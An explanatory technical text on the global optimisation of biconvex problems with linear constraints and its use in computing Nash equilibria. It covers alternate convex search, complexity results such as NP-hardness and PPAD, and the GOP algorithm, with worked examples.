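# Global optimisation of biconvex problems with linear constraints, and its use in finding equilibria of games

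## Biconvex problems and Nash equilibria: the basic ideas

Mathematical optimisation is the study of how to minimise or maximise a function, called the objective, by choosing the values of its variables subject to constraints. Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose. Its central notion is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. Finding an equilibrium can be written as an optimisation problem. This problem would be easy if it were convex, but it rarely is. It can often be biconvex, meaning that it is convex in each of two blocks of variables when the other is fixed.

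Biconvex problems also arise outside games. *Disciplined Biconvex Programming* (Zhu and Boedecker, 2025) lists applications in machine learning, signal processing, recommender systems and control. Many of these problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. Most practitioners therefore use heuristics that improve one block of variables at a time and often reach a good enough answer. Global optimisation methods are slower, but they prove that their answer is within a stated tolerance of the best. This proof is especially useful in games, because a point that is merely good may not be an equilibrium.

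### Convex and biconvex functions

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A disc is convex and a ring is not. A function f on a convex set is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between two of its points:

f(λz + (1 − λ)w) ≤ λf(z) + (1 − λ)f(w) for all points z and w and all λ between 0 and 1.

The function x² is convex. Convexity matters because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one. The lecture notes *Convexity, Convex Relaxations, and Global Optimization Algorithms* (2002) contain the short proof. Suppose z is a local minimum and the function has a lower value at some other point w. The chord from z to w slopes downwards and the graph lies on or below it, so there are points arbitrarily close to z with lower values, which contradicts z being a local minimum. So when a method for solving a convex problem goes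 downhill until it can go no further, it has found a global minimum.

A biconvex function has two blocks of variables, x and y, and is convex in each when the other is fixed. The simplest example is the product xy. When y is fixed at 3, it becomes 3x, which is a straight line, and it is likewise linear in y when x is fixed. Functions like this, which are linear in each block separately, are called bilinear. But xy is not convex in both variables together. It equals x² along the line x = y, where it curves upwards, and −x² along the line x = −y, where it curves downwards, so its graph is a saddle. Zhu and Boedecker give a general way to construct biconvex functions by applying a convex function to an expression that is linear in each block, up to a constant. Most biconvex functions in applications have this form.

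A biconvex problem is to minimise a biconvex objective function over a feasible set, the set of points that satisfy the constraints. The constraints may be biconvex too, but the problems here mostly have linear ones, which are equations or inequalities, such as 2x − y ≤ 3, that only add up constant multiples of the variables. Linear constraints always give a convex feasible set, so the difficulty comes only from the objective function.

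It matters whether the constraints restrict each block separately. In the box −1 ≤ x ≤ 2, −1 ≤ y ≤ 1, the allowed values of x do not depend on y. *Minimization of a Non-Separable Objective Function Subject to Disjoint Constraints* treats this case. A constraint such as x + y ≤ 1 links the blocks, so fixing y restricts x. In *Jointly Constrained Bilinear Programming*, Al-Khayyal (1986) uses the example of minimising the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ over non-negative vectors x and y with −Mx + y = q, where the matrix M and the vector q are given. Here x determines y.

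### Optima and bounds

Three notions of optimum apply to such problems, and the product xy on the box above has a point of each sort.

- At (2, −1) the product is −2. No feasible point has a lower value, so this is a global optimum.
- At (−1, 1) the product is −1. Every small step within the box raises it, so this is a local optimum, though not a global one.
- At (0, 0) the product is 0. With y at zero it stays 0 whatever x does, and likewise with the roles exchanged. A point that no change of one block alone can improve is a partial optimum. This one is not even a local optimum, since a diagonal step to (0.1, −0.1) lowers the value to −0.01.

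Every local optimum of a biconvex problem is also a partial optimum, because the problem is convex in each block of variables and a local optimum of a convex problem is global. The converse is false, since the origin is a partial optimum but not a local one. Zhu and Boedecker note that for differentiable problems the partial optima are exactly the stationary points, which include saddle points.

To prove that a point is a global optimum, one needs bounds on the optimal value. In minimisation, the best point found so far gives an upper bound. A lower bound must hold at infinitely many feasible points, so testing points one by one cannot establish it. The usual way to get one is to solve a relaxation, an easier and generally convex problem in which the objective is replaced by a convex function that nowhere exceeds it. The minimum of this function is a lower bound because it is no higher than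 the function's value at the true minimiser, which is no higher than the true minimum.

The optimality gap, δ, is the difference between the upper and lower bounds. In the box, |x| is at most 2 and |y| is at most 1, so xy cannot be less than −2. A solver that has found only (−1, 1) has an upper bound of −1, a lower bound of −2 and a gap of 1, so it has to keep searching. Once it finds (2, −1), the gap is zero, which proves that this point is optimal. In practice, a solver stops when the gap falls below a tolerance set by the user.

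### Finite games and their equilibria

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) describes a finite game by a finite number of players, a finite list of pure strategies for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of pure strategies. A mixed strategy gives each of a player's pure strategies a probability. These probabilities are non-negative and add up to one, so the constraints on them are linear and separate for each player. A profile is a choice of one strategy, pure or mixed, for every player. A player's expected payoff from a profile is the sum of the player's payoffs over all combinations of pure strategies, each multiplied by the probability of that combination.

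In one of Nash's examples, the first of two players chooses a or b and the second chooses α or β. Each cell of the payoff table lists the first player's payoff, then the second's.

| | α | β |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 2 | −1, −4 |
| **b** | −4, −1 | 2, 1 |

Let p be the probability of a and q the probability of α. The expected payoffs are

u₁ = 8pq − 3p − 6q + 2 and u₂ = 8pq − 5p − 2q + 1.

Both contain the product pq. With two players, expected payoffs always have this bilinear form; with n players they contain products of n probabilities.

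A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most when the others' strategies stay fixed. Against q, the first player expects 2q − 1 from a and 2 − 6q from b, so a is better when q is above 3/8 and b when it is below. The second player expects 3p − 1 from α and 1 − 5p from β, so α is better when p is above 1/4. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every strategy is a best response to the rest. This game has three equilibria. In (a, α) the players get 1 and 2, and in (b, β) they get 2 and 1. In the third, p = 1/4 and q = 3/8, so both players are indifferent between their pure strategies and each expects −1/4.

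Nash also observed that when the opponents' strategies are fixed, no mixed strategy can beat the best pure one. To test whether a profile is an equilibrium, it is therefore enough to check whether any player can gain by switching to one of their finitely many pure strategies.

A player's regret is the most that this player could gain by deviating alone. An ε-equilibrium is a profile in which every player's regret is at most ε, and an exact equilibrium is the case ε = 0. When both players toss a fair coin (p = q = 1/2), each has an expected payoff of −1/2. The first could get 0 by switching to a, a regret of 1/2, and the second could get 1/2 by switching to α, a regret of 1, so the coin tosses form a 1-equilibrium. Rounding the mixed equilibrium to p = 0.25 and q = 0.4 gives a 0.15-equilibrium, since the first player's regret is 0.15 and the second has none.

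### From existence to minimisation

Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. He first published a proof in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950). His 1951 proof uses a quantity that is useful well beyond it. For each pure strategy of each player, this quantity is the player's gain from switching to that strategy, or zero if switching would bring a loss. Nash then adds each gain to the probability of the corresponding strategy and divides by one plus the sum of that player's gains, so that the player's probabilities still sum to one. In the example, this rule moves the coin tosses to p = 2/3 and q = 3/4.

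The rule is continuous and maps profiles to profiles, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one profile unchanged. Such a profile must be an equilibrium. At least one of the pure strategies a player uses earns no more than the player's average, so its gain is zero. Its probability can stay the same only if the divisor is one, which means that all of the player's gains are zero.

This argument settles that an equilibrium exists without locating it. But the gains also provide something to minimise. McKelvey, in *A Liapunov Function for Nash Equilibria*, used them to turn the search into a standard minimisation problem, and McKelvey and McLennan (1996), in *Computation of Equilibria in Finite Games*, state the function in this form:

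v = the sum, over all players and all their pure strategies, of (gain from switching to that strategy)²,

where losses again count as zero. The function v is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the equilibria.

In the example, v is 0 at (a, α), where p = q = 1, and at (b, β), where p = q = 0. Halfway between them, where both players toss a coin, v is (1/2)² + 1² = 1.25. The graph rises above the chord there, so v is not convex. It is still biconvex. In a two-player game, each gain, before losses are set to zero, is a linear function of either player's probabilities plus a constant. Setting losses to zero and squaring is a convex operation, so the recipe above applies. No convex function of p and q can have exactly this game's equilibria as its minimum points, because the minimum points of a convex function form a convex set, and three isolated equilibria do not.

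With three or more players, the gains contain products of three or more probabilities, and v is in general no longer biconvex in two blocks. Yaji and Bhatnagar (2018), in *A bi-convex optimization problem to compute Nash equilibrium in n-player games*, add variables for the joint probabilities of the players' actions. The resulting problem has a biconvex objective and linear constraints, and the zeros of the objective are again exactly the equilibria.

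Because v cannot be negative, any point where it is zero is a global optimum, and anyone can confirm this by recomputing the gains. Nash's theorem guarantees that every finite game has such a point. We therefore know in advance that the minimum is zero, so a positive value always means that the search is unfinished. A solution to Al-Khayyal's problem is also a point where the objective is zero, but for some M and q no such point exists.

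A method that minimises v may still stop at a local minimum where v is positive, which is not an equilibrium. McKelvey and McLennan warn of this and advise checking the value of v once the method has converged. Lower bounds help even though the overall minimum is already known to be zero, because a solver can compute them for parts of the strategy space. If v has a positive lower bound on a region, that region contains no equilibrium and the solver can discard it.

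A computer usually finds a point where the objective is slightly above zero, not exactly zero. With three or more players, an equilibrium can have irrational probabilities even when all payoffs are rational. In the simplified three-player poker game that Nash solved, one probability is (21 − √321)/10, about 0.308. In the two-player example, the rounded profile has an objective value of 0.15² = 0.0225, which is also the gap δ because the true minimum is zero. The larger regret is 0.15. We use δ for the error in the objective and ε for the error in payoffs because they are different quantities.

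### Three questions for a solver

A user may want one equilibrium, the best equilibrium, or a proof that no equilibrium of a certain kind exists. Neumaier, in *Complete search for constrained global optimization*, draws a similar distinction with three questions about thirteen balls of equal size that all touch a central ball. The first is whether the central ball can be the same size as the others, and it cannot. The second is how large it must be, and the answer is about 1.09 times the radius of the others. The third is which pairs of radii work, and answering it requires the whole set of solutions.

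To find one equilibrium, a solver needs only a point whose value is zero or close enough to it, and it can find that point by any method, including guessing. The task is still not easy. Černý, Das Gupta and Kroer (2025) point out in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* that even approximating an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for general games with two or more players. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows a fast general method. Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are an exception that solvers can handle in polynomial time.

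The best equilibrium might be the one with the highest total payoff, or the one that gives a particular player the most. The optimal value is then no longer known in advance, and a solver has to show that no equilibrium is better than the one it has found. A crude bound is enough to show this in Nash's example. No cell of the table has a total payoff above 3, so no profile does either, and (a, α) and (b, β) both reach 3. In most games the cell with the highest total is not an equilibrium, and a useful bound is much harder to find.

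Proofs of non-existence are useful despite Nash's theorem, because the theorem covers only finite games, and only equilibria on which the user places no further conditions. For instance, the example has no equilibrium in which both players get at least 1.5. To prove this, one has to know that the list of three equilibria is complete, or else rule out every part of the strategy space. This requires a complete method, one that is sure to find a solution if one exists, given enough time. A local search that fails to find such an equilibrium does not prove that none exists, because the search may have missed the part of the space that contains it.

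## Why solving one block at a time can fail

The usual heuristic for a biconvex problem is alternate convex search, which minimises over x with y fixed, then over y with x fixed, and repeats. Each step is a convex problem that standard software solves reliably. *Global Optimization for Value Function Approximation* (2010) describes alternate convex search as the most common and simplest approximate algorithm for bilinear problems. However, the method can stop at a point that is not even a local minimum, and this can happen with only two variables.

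### A two-variable example

Gorski, Pfeuffer and Klamroth (2007), in their survey of biconvex optimisation, adapt this problem from Floudas and Visweswaran (1990):

minimise f(x, y) = −x + xy − y

subject to −6x + 8y ≤ 3, 3x − y ≤ 3, and x and y between 0 and 1.5.

The feasible set is a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1.5, 1.5) and (0, 0.375). The objective equals (x − 1)(y − 1) − 1, so its graph is a saddle centred at (1, 1), where its value is −1. The objective is below −1 only when one variable is above 1 and the other is below 1. The feasible points that satisfy this form two small triangles on opposite sides of the centre, each with a local minimum on its outer edge. The global minimum is −13/12, about −1.083, at (7/6, 1/2). The other local minimum is about −1.005, at about (0.917, 1.0625).

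Alternate convex search works as follows:

1. Choose a feasible starting point.
2. Keep y fixed and find the x that minimises f among those the constraints allow for this y.
3. Keep this new x fixed and find the best y in the same way.
4. Stop if f has fallen by less than a chosen tolerance. Otherwise go back to step 2.

With y fixed, f is linear in x with slope y − 1. The best x is therefore the largest one allowed, 1 + y/3, when y is below 1, and the smallest one allowed, (8y − 3)/6, when y is above 1. Likewise, the best y is the smallest one allowed when x is above 1 and the largest when x is below 1.

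Suppose the search starts at y = 0.2. Step 2 gives x = 1.067. Since x is above 1, the best y is the smallest one allowed, which is still 0.2 because of the constraint 3x − y ≤ 3. The search stops at (1.067, 0.2), where f is −1.053. Moving along the edge towards (7/6, 1/2) would lower f, but this requires changing x and y together.

The same thing happens from every starting y between 0 and 1. The search stops after one round at (1 + y/3, y), where the objective is

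−13/12 + (y − 1/2)²/3.

In this range, only y = 0.5 leads to the global minimum. Every point on the edge from (1, 0) to (4/3, 1) is a partial optimum, and so is every point on the edge from (5/6, 1) to (1, 9/8), which contains the other local minimum.

A start at y = 1.4 takes longer. The search first sets x to 1.367, where f is −0.853, then y to 1.1, where f is −0.963, and then x to 0.967, where f is −1.003. The largest y allowed is now 1.1, so the search stops, this time on the edge that does not contain the global minimum. A start at y = 1.25 happens to reach the global minimum in one round. A start at y = 1.5 stays at (1.5, 1.5), because that is the only feasible point with x = 1.5 or y = 1.5. There f is −0.75, although it has lower values right next to that point.

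Ignoring ties, the starting values of y that lead to the global minimum are 0.5, 1.25, 1.4375 and so on, each four times closer to 1.5 than the one before. A starting y drawn uniformly from the interval equals one of these values with probability zero.

The search does so badly here because the constraints link x and y. If we instead minimise xy over the box −1 ≤ x ≤ 2, −1 ≤ y ≤ 1, which doesn't link them, every negative starting y leads to the global minimum at (2, −1) and every positive one to the local minimum at (−1, 1), so half of the starts succeed. Linked constraints also break the equivalence between partial optima and stationary points that Zhu and Boedecker note. The point (1.067, 0.2) is a partial optimum but not stationary, because f decreases at a nonzero rate along the edge. Projected gradient descent moves both variables at once, so it could follow this edge downhill, but from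 other starting points it can still end at the worse local minimum.

### What the search guarantees

Gorski and colleagues collect the convergence results for alternate convex search. The simplest is that the objective never rises, because each step could leave its block unchanged. If the objective is also bounded below, its values converge.

For the points themselves, suppose that f is continuous, that x and y range over separate closed sets, and that the points stay in a bounded region. The sequence then has at least one limit point (x\*, y\*), and every limit point is a partial optimum. To see why, note that after each x-step

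f(xₖ₊₁, yₖ) ≤ f(x, yₖ) for every allowed x.

The left side tends to f(x\*, y\*) because the objective values all converge to the same number. The right side tends to f(x, y\*) along the subsequence that approaches the limit point. So no change of x alone improves on (x\*, y\*), and the argument for y is similar. If each block also has a unique best choice at every limit point, the steps shrink to zero. Without uniqueness, the search may jump between equally good points forever, so the stopping rule above is based on the objective rather than the distance moved.

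None of this guarantees a global or even a local minimum. In games, however, the global minimum is known to be zero, so if the search stalls at a positive value, the user knows to start again. In Nash's two-player example, the function v is the sum of the squared gains from deviating. Starting from the coin tosses p = q = 1/2, v is 1.25. The best p is 5/17, about 0.294, which lowers v to 0.53. The best q is then about 0.377, which lowers v to 0.048, and the next p, almost exactly 0.25, lowers it to 0.0002. The search is approaching the mixed equilibrium at (1/4, 3/8).

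### Why restarts give no certificate

For most objectives the minimum is not known in advance, so the user cannot tell when to stop restarting. In the two-variable problem, a hundred starts spread evenly between y = 0 and y = 1 would come very close to −13/12, but each run gives only an upper bound on the minimum. The best lower bound available without further work comes from the box, where x − 1 and y − 1 both lie between −1 and 0.5, so their product is at least −0.5 and f is at least −1.5. The gap δ therefore stays at about 0.42 however many more runs are made. Liberti (2008) points out in *Introduction to Global Optimization* that virtually all stopping tests in optimisation are local, and that a local test proves global optimality only if the problem is convex.

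The number of starts needed can also grow very fast with the number of variables. Suppose a problem consists of twenty copies of the example, and each copy's starting y is drawn at random between 0 and 1. The chance that all twenty end with y between 0.4 and 0.6 is 0.2²⁰, about one in 10¹⁴. A solver could treat these copies separately, but most large problems can't be split up this way because their variables interact.

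### NP-hardness

Even a better algorithm is unlikely to solve every biconvex problem quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class of those that a computer can answer in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every question in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP itself. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, December 2026) calls this question the biggest open problem in mathematics. Its example of a hard problem is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other (a clique).

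A theorem of Motzkin and Straus turns this problem into continuous optimisation. *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function* (Ahmadi and Zhang, 2020) uses the theorem in its proofs. Each person i gets a probability xᵢ, the probabilities add up to one, and the goal is to maximise the sum of xᵢxⱼ over all ordered pairs of friends. The maximum is 1 − 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest clique. With three mutual friends, setting each probability to 1/3 gives six terms of 1/9, which add up to 2/3, or 1 − 1/3. Solving this optimisation problem therefore also gives the size of the largest clique.

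The objective is quadratic, but we can make it bilinear by introducing a copy u of the variables, adding the linear constraints u = x, and replacing each product xᵢxⱼ by xᵢuⱼ. This works for any quadratic objective, so minimising a bilinear function under linked linear constraints is at least as hard as quadratic programming, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. Alternate convex search cannot leave its starting point in the new problem, because fixing u also fixes x.

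Without the constraints u = x, the clique problem is trivial, because putting all of x on one person and all of u on one of that person's friends gives a sum of 1. But some bilinear problems are hard even when the blocks have separate constraints. *Global Optimization for Value Function Approximation* cites a 1992 proof by Bennett and Mangasarian that solving bilinear programs is NP-complete. A more recent result, in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025), covers bilinear functions with values between −1 and 1 when each block ranges over its own unit box. For some fixed constant, it is NP-complete to tell whether such a function exceeds a target by at least that constant somewhere or never exceeds the target. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a gap δ below this constant on every such problem. Some corner of the boxes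 is always optimal, but a box in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, so checking them all takes exponential time.

The number of negative eigenvalues of a quadratic function counts the independent directions in which its graph curves downwards. If there are none, the function is convex, and Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan showed in 1979 that it can be minimised under linear constraints in polynomial time. Sahni had shown in 1974 that the problem is NP-hard when the graph curves downwards in every direction. Pardalos and Vavasis (1991) proved in *Quadratic programming with one negative eigenvalue is NP-hard* that a single such direction is enough to make it NP-hard. The product xy has exactly one negative eigenvalue, since xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. Combined with the copying trick, their theorem implies that a problem with linear constraints can be NP-hard even if its objective contains only one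 product of two variables and is otherwise linear.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Minarchenko and Khamisov (2020), in *On minimization of a quadratic function with one negative eigenvalue*, expect such problems to be fairly manageable in practice. They split the feasible set along the one concave variable and minimise a convex approximation on each piece. A hundred pieces may be plenty for one variable, but splitting along ten such variables that finely would make 10²⁰ boxes, so a solver has to discard most of the space without examining it in such detail.

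Even a local minimum can be hard to find. Ahmadi and Zhang proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a local minimum of a quadratic function over a bounded set defined by linear constraints, or even a point reasonably near one. They build a problem from a friendship network and a number r. If the network contains r people, no two of whom are friends, all local minima lie on a face of the feasible set far from the origin. Otherwise, the origin is the only local minimum. Finding a point reasonably near any local minimum would therefore determine whether the network contains such a group, which is an NP-hard question.

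### Finding an equilibrium: the class PPAD

Choosing the best Nash equilibrium is NP-hard. Finding any equilibrium is a different kind of problem, because every finite game has an equilibrium and so deciding whether one exists is trivial. Describing its difficulty requires another complexity class, PPAD (polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs), which Papadimitriou introduced in 1994.

The class PPAD is defined using a problem called End-of-Line. The problem concerns a network of up to 2ⁿ nodes joined by arrows, in which each node has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. The network is too large to write down, but two small circuits compute the next and previous nodes for any given node. We know one node that has an arrow going out and none coming in, and the task is to find another node where a path starts or ends. Such a node must exist, because the path from the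 known node can't revisit a node and the network is finite. But following that path may take about 2ⁿ steps, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. PPAD contains every search problem that can be translated into End-of-Line in polynomial time.

Finding an approximate equilibrium belongs to PPAD because Brouwer's theorem, on which Nash's proof relies, has a proof that follows a path of this kind through a fine grid. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) proved that the problem is PPAD-complete, and *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2009) proved this for games with only two players. Every problem in PPAD can therefore be translated into finding an equilibrium, so a fast method for finding equilibria would solve all of them quickly.

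These proofs require the regret ε to shrink as the game grows. Polynomial-time methods exist for some fixed values of ε. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the best of them guarantee an ε of about 0.31 for two players and slightly above 0.5 for three, according to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026). But Rubinstein showed in 2016 that if End-of-Line takes nearly exponential time, a hypothesis known as PPAD-ETH, then below some fixed ε even two-player games need quasi-polynomial time, roughly N to the power log N.

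Deng and colleagues extend this to every fixed ε below 1, provided that the game has enough players. They translate a game into a larger one so that even a very rough equilibrium of the larger game yields a good equilibrium of the original. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every profile is trivially a 1-equilibrium. Under PPAD-ETH, no polynomial-time algorithm can mprove on this guarantee by a fixed amount for every number of players. Recent preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude report faster algorithms for the logic problem 3-SAT. If correct, these would refute a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. Deng and colleagues note that the reported results do not directly contradict PPAD-ETH, which already allows for savings of that size.

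Alternate convex search stops at partial optima, which for a bilinear function over the unit box are exactly the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum. Over the unit box, the derivative in each variable must be zero if the variable is strictly between 0 and 1, at least zero if the variable is 0, and at most zero if the variable is 1. In *The Complexity of Computing KKT Solutions of Quadratic Programs*, Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues (2023) proved that finding a KKT point of a quadratic function over the box is complete for CLS (continuous local search), the class of problems in both PPAD and PLS. PLS is the class of searches in which every step improves some measure of progress.

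Their proof needed squared variables, which bilinear functions do not have. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, found that the problem is still CLS-complete without the squares. Their functions contain only products of different variables, though the variables need not split into two blocks. The KKT points correspond to the equilibria of network games in which each pair of neighbours shares a common payoff.

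The size of the coefficients also matters. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Ioannidis (2026), in *The Complexity of KKT Points of Quadratic Programs with Polynomially-Bounded Coefficients*, point out that the problem without squares is easy when the coefficients are small integers. A search can start at any corner of the box and switch one variable between 0 and 1 whenever this lowers the objective. Each switch lowers the objective by at least one, and the objective's range is limited, so the search soon reaches a corner that no switch improves, which is a KKT point. They also proved that the problem with squares stays CLS-complete even when the coefficients are small.

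## The GOP algorithm: bounds from a primal and a relaxed dual problem

Floudas and Visweswaran introduced the Global Optimization algorithm, GOP, in 1990. Like alternate convex search, it fixes one block of variables and solves a convex problem in the other. Alternate convex search keeps only its latest point, but GOP also keeps a lower bound on the objective from every problem it has solved. It next tries the value of y at which these bounds are lowest. The bounds let GOP leave a partial optimum and prove when it has found a global one.

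GOP developed from Benders' decomposition, a method for problems that become much simpler once certain "complicating" variables are fixed. *A global optimization algorithm for sparse mixed membership matrix factorization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) traces GOP back to Benders' work on mixed integer problems, through Geoffrion's extension to nonlinear ones. In the description below, y is the block of complicating variables.

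### One iteration

Suppose we want to minimise f(x, y) subject to g(x, y) ≤ 0 and h(x, y) = 0, where every variable has a lower and an upper bound. An iteration goes as follows:

1. Fix y at a value Y and minimise f over x. This convex problem is the primal problem. Call its solution x̄.
2. Take the Lagrange multipliers μ and λ from the primal problem. A multiplier measures how fast the optimal value changes when its constraint shifts slightly. Use them to form the Lagrange function L(x, y) = f(x, y) + μg(x, y) + λh(x, y), in which y is free again.
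3. Replace L by its tangent in x at x̄.
4. Set each connected x variable, meaning one whose slope in L depends on y, to its lower or upper bound. For each combination of these bounds, minimise the tangent over the values of y to which that combination applies. These are the relaxed dual problems. Store each minimum and the y that attains it.
5. Compare the best primal value so far with the lowest stored minimum. Stop if the gap is at most δ. Otherwise, take the y that belongs to the lowest stored minimum as the next Y.

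The primal value is an upper bound because x̄ and Y together form a feasible point. *A Deterministic Global Optimization Method for Variational Inference* (2017), which applies GOP to approximating probability distributions, explains why the relaxed dual problem gives a lower bound. The relaxed dual has fewer constraints than the original problem, so its minimum cannot be higher.

The Lagrange function L is at most f at any feasible point, because h is zero there, g is zero or negative, and μ is never negative. For fixed y, L is convex in x, so its tangent lies on or below it. The tangent is therefore a lower bound on f at every feasible point, including those with values of y that the algorithm has not tried.

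GOP minimises the tangent over the box of x values to get a bound that depends on y alone. This is easy because the tangent is linear in x, so the minimum is at the lower bound of xᵢ if the slope in xᵢ is positive and at the upper bound if it is negative. The signs of the slopes depend on y, so they divide the y space into regions, each with its own combination of bounds. Floudas and Visweswaran call these sign conditions qualifying constraints.

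At y = Y, all the slopes are zero, because x̄ minimises L there. (This requires treating the bounds on x as constraints with their own multipliers.) The tangent then equals the primal value, so the new lower bound is exact at Y. The boundaries of all the regions also pass through Y, because the slopes are zero there.

### A cubic with two local minima

One of the examples that Floudas and Visweswaran use is to minimise −6y + 4.5y² − y³ for y between 0 and 3. The function has a local minimum of −2.5 at y = 1, a local maximum of −2 at y = 2 and its global minimum of −4.5 at y = 3. It has only one variable and is not biconvex as it stands, but adding two variables turns it into a bilinear problem:

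minimise −6x₁ + 4.5x₂ − x₂y

subject to x₁ = y and x₂ = x₁y, with x₁ between 0 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 9.

Suppose GOP starts at y = 2. The only feasible x is then (2, 4), so the primal value is −2. The multipliers are 1 for x₁ − y = 0 and −2.5 for x₂ − x₁y = 0, which gives

L = (y − 2)(2.5x₁ − x₂) − y.

This is already linear in x, so it is its own tangent. The two connected variables have four combinations of bounds. When y is above 2, L is lowest at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 9, where it equals 18 − 10y, with a minimum over the region of −12 at y = 3. When y is below 2, L is lowest at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0, where it equals 6.5y − 15, with a minimum of −15 at y = 0. The other two combinations apply only at y = 2 and do not affect the lower bound. After one iteration, the upper bound is −2 and the lower bound is −15.

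The second iteration uses y = 0, where the primal value is 0, so the upper bound stays at −2. The new Lagrange function gives the lower bound −15y. Between 0 and 2, the earlier bound 6.5y − 15 also holds, so the lower bound there is the higher of the two. It is smallest where they cross, at y = 0.70, with a value of −10.47. The lowest stored value is now the −12 from the other region, so the third iteration uses y = 3 and finds the global minimum.

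| Iteration | y | Primal value | Upper bound | Lower bound | Next y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | −2 | −15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −12 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | −4.5 | −4.5 | −10.47 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.70 | −2.34 | −4.5 | −7.66 | 1.13 |

If the bounds on x stay as they are, the gap first falls below 0.01 at iteration 13. The last ten iterations only raise the lower bound, without improving the solution. Alternate convex search leaves this work out.

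These regions form a branch-and-bound tree. The root is the whole range from 0 to 3, which the first iteration splits into two children at y = 2. Each later iteration splits the leaf with the lowest bound. A child inherits all its ancestors' lower bounds and adds one, so splitting never worsens the overall lower bound. GOP never needs to split a leaf whose bound is above the best primal value. For instance, the sixth iteration splits the range from 2 to 3 at y = 2.42, and the left part then has a lower bound of −3.68. This is above the best primal value, so the left part cannot contain the global minimum.

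GOP also makes progress on the two-variable example where alternate convex search, started from y = 0.2, stops at once with an objective of −1.053. GOP starts with the same primal problem, but then finds lower bounds of −1.1 for y below 0.2 and −2.7 for y above 0.2. The −2.7 bound occurs at y = 1.5, so GOP solves the primal problem there next, where the objective is only −0.75. It then moves to y = 0.70, where the objective is −1.070. This is already better than the result of alternate convex search, and GOP will continue towards the global minimum of −1.083.

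### Where the slack comes from

The first lower bound for the cubic, −15, is far below −4.5. *Decomposition and Interval Arithmetic Applied to the Global Minimization of Polynomial and Rational Functions*, a 1992 report from the research centre GERAD, explains why. For polynomials, GOP is equivalent to a method from interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges of numbers instead of single numbers.

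In the example, we can write the cubic exactly as

−2 + (y − 2)(−1 + 2.5y − y²).

The second bracket is the slope of the chord from the point at y = 2 to the point at y. Replacing y with x₁ and y² with x₂ in that bracket turns the expression into the Lagrange function. GOP lets x₁ and x₂ vary independently, as if y could be 0 while y² was 9, so the slope can be anywhere between −10 and 6.5, although its true range is −2.5 to 0.5625. With the true range, the first iteration would give bounds of −3.125 and −4.5 instead of −15 and −12, and GOP would try y = 3 in the second iteration and finish.

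The GERAD report also describes several more efficient variants that use other forms of interval arithmetic. This counts against GOP as a method for polynomials, but its guarantee still holds because a loose bound is still valid. A simple improvement is to tighten the ranges of x in each region. When y is between 2 and 3, x₁ must be at least 2, and when y is between 0 and 2, x₁ is at most 2. Using these limits in the first iteration raises the bounds from −12 to −7 and from −15 to −10.

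### The convergence theorem

Floudas and Visweswaran proved that GOP stops after finitely many iterations for any tolerance δ above zero, with a point whose objective value is within δ of the global minimum. They write ε for this tolerance, but it is an error in the objective value. The main conditions are:

- The variables x and y range over closed, bounded, convex sets.
- The objective and the inequality constraints are continuous and convex in each block when the other is fixed. The equality constraints are linear in each block.
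- The primal problem satisfies a constraint qualification for every y, so that multipliers exist, and the multipliers stay bounded.

A constraint qualification rules out degenerate feasible sets for which no multiplier gives a lower bound equal to the minimum. For example, the problem of minimising x subject to x² ≤ 0 has only one feasible point, x = 0, so its minimum is 0. For any positive μ, the Lagrange function x + μx² has minimum −1/(4μ). This approaches 0 as μ grows but never reaches it, so the lower bound never meets the upper bound. A common qualification is Slater's condition, which requires some x to satisfy every inequality strictly. If the constraints are linear in x, multipliers exist without this condition.

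When linear constraints link x and y, some values of y may have no feasible x, so the primal problem has no solution there. GOP then minimises the constraint violation instead and uses the resulting multipliers to exclude that y and others that are infeasible for the same reason.

Finite convergence follows from a limit on how fast each lower bound can fall. Each lower bound equals the primal value at the Y that produced it and, because the multipliers stay bounded, decreases away from Y at no more than a fixed rate K. If the algorithm picks a new y closer than δ/K to an earlier one on the same branch of the tree, the lower bound at the new y is within δ of a primal value, and so of the upper bound, and the algorithm stops. Until then, the values of y on a branch are at least δ/K apart, and a bounded set can contain only finitely many such points.

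For the cubic, K is 15. With δ = 0.01, this argument gives an upper bound of about 4,500 iterations, but GOP takes only 13. The number of points that fit grows exponentially with the number of y variables, so the theorem does not guarantee a practical running time. It also does not cover δ = 0. In the example, the gap shrinks by about two thirds in each of the last few iterations but never reaches zero.

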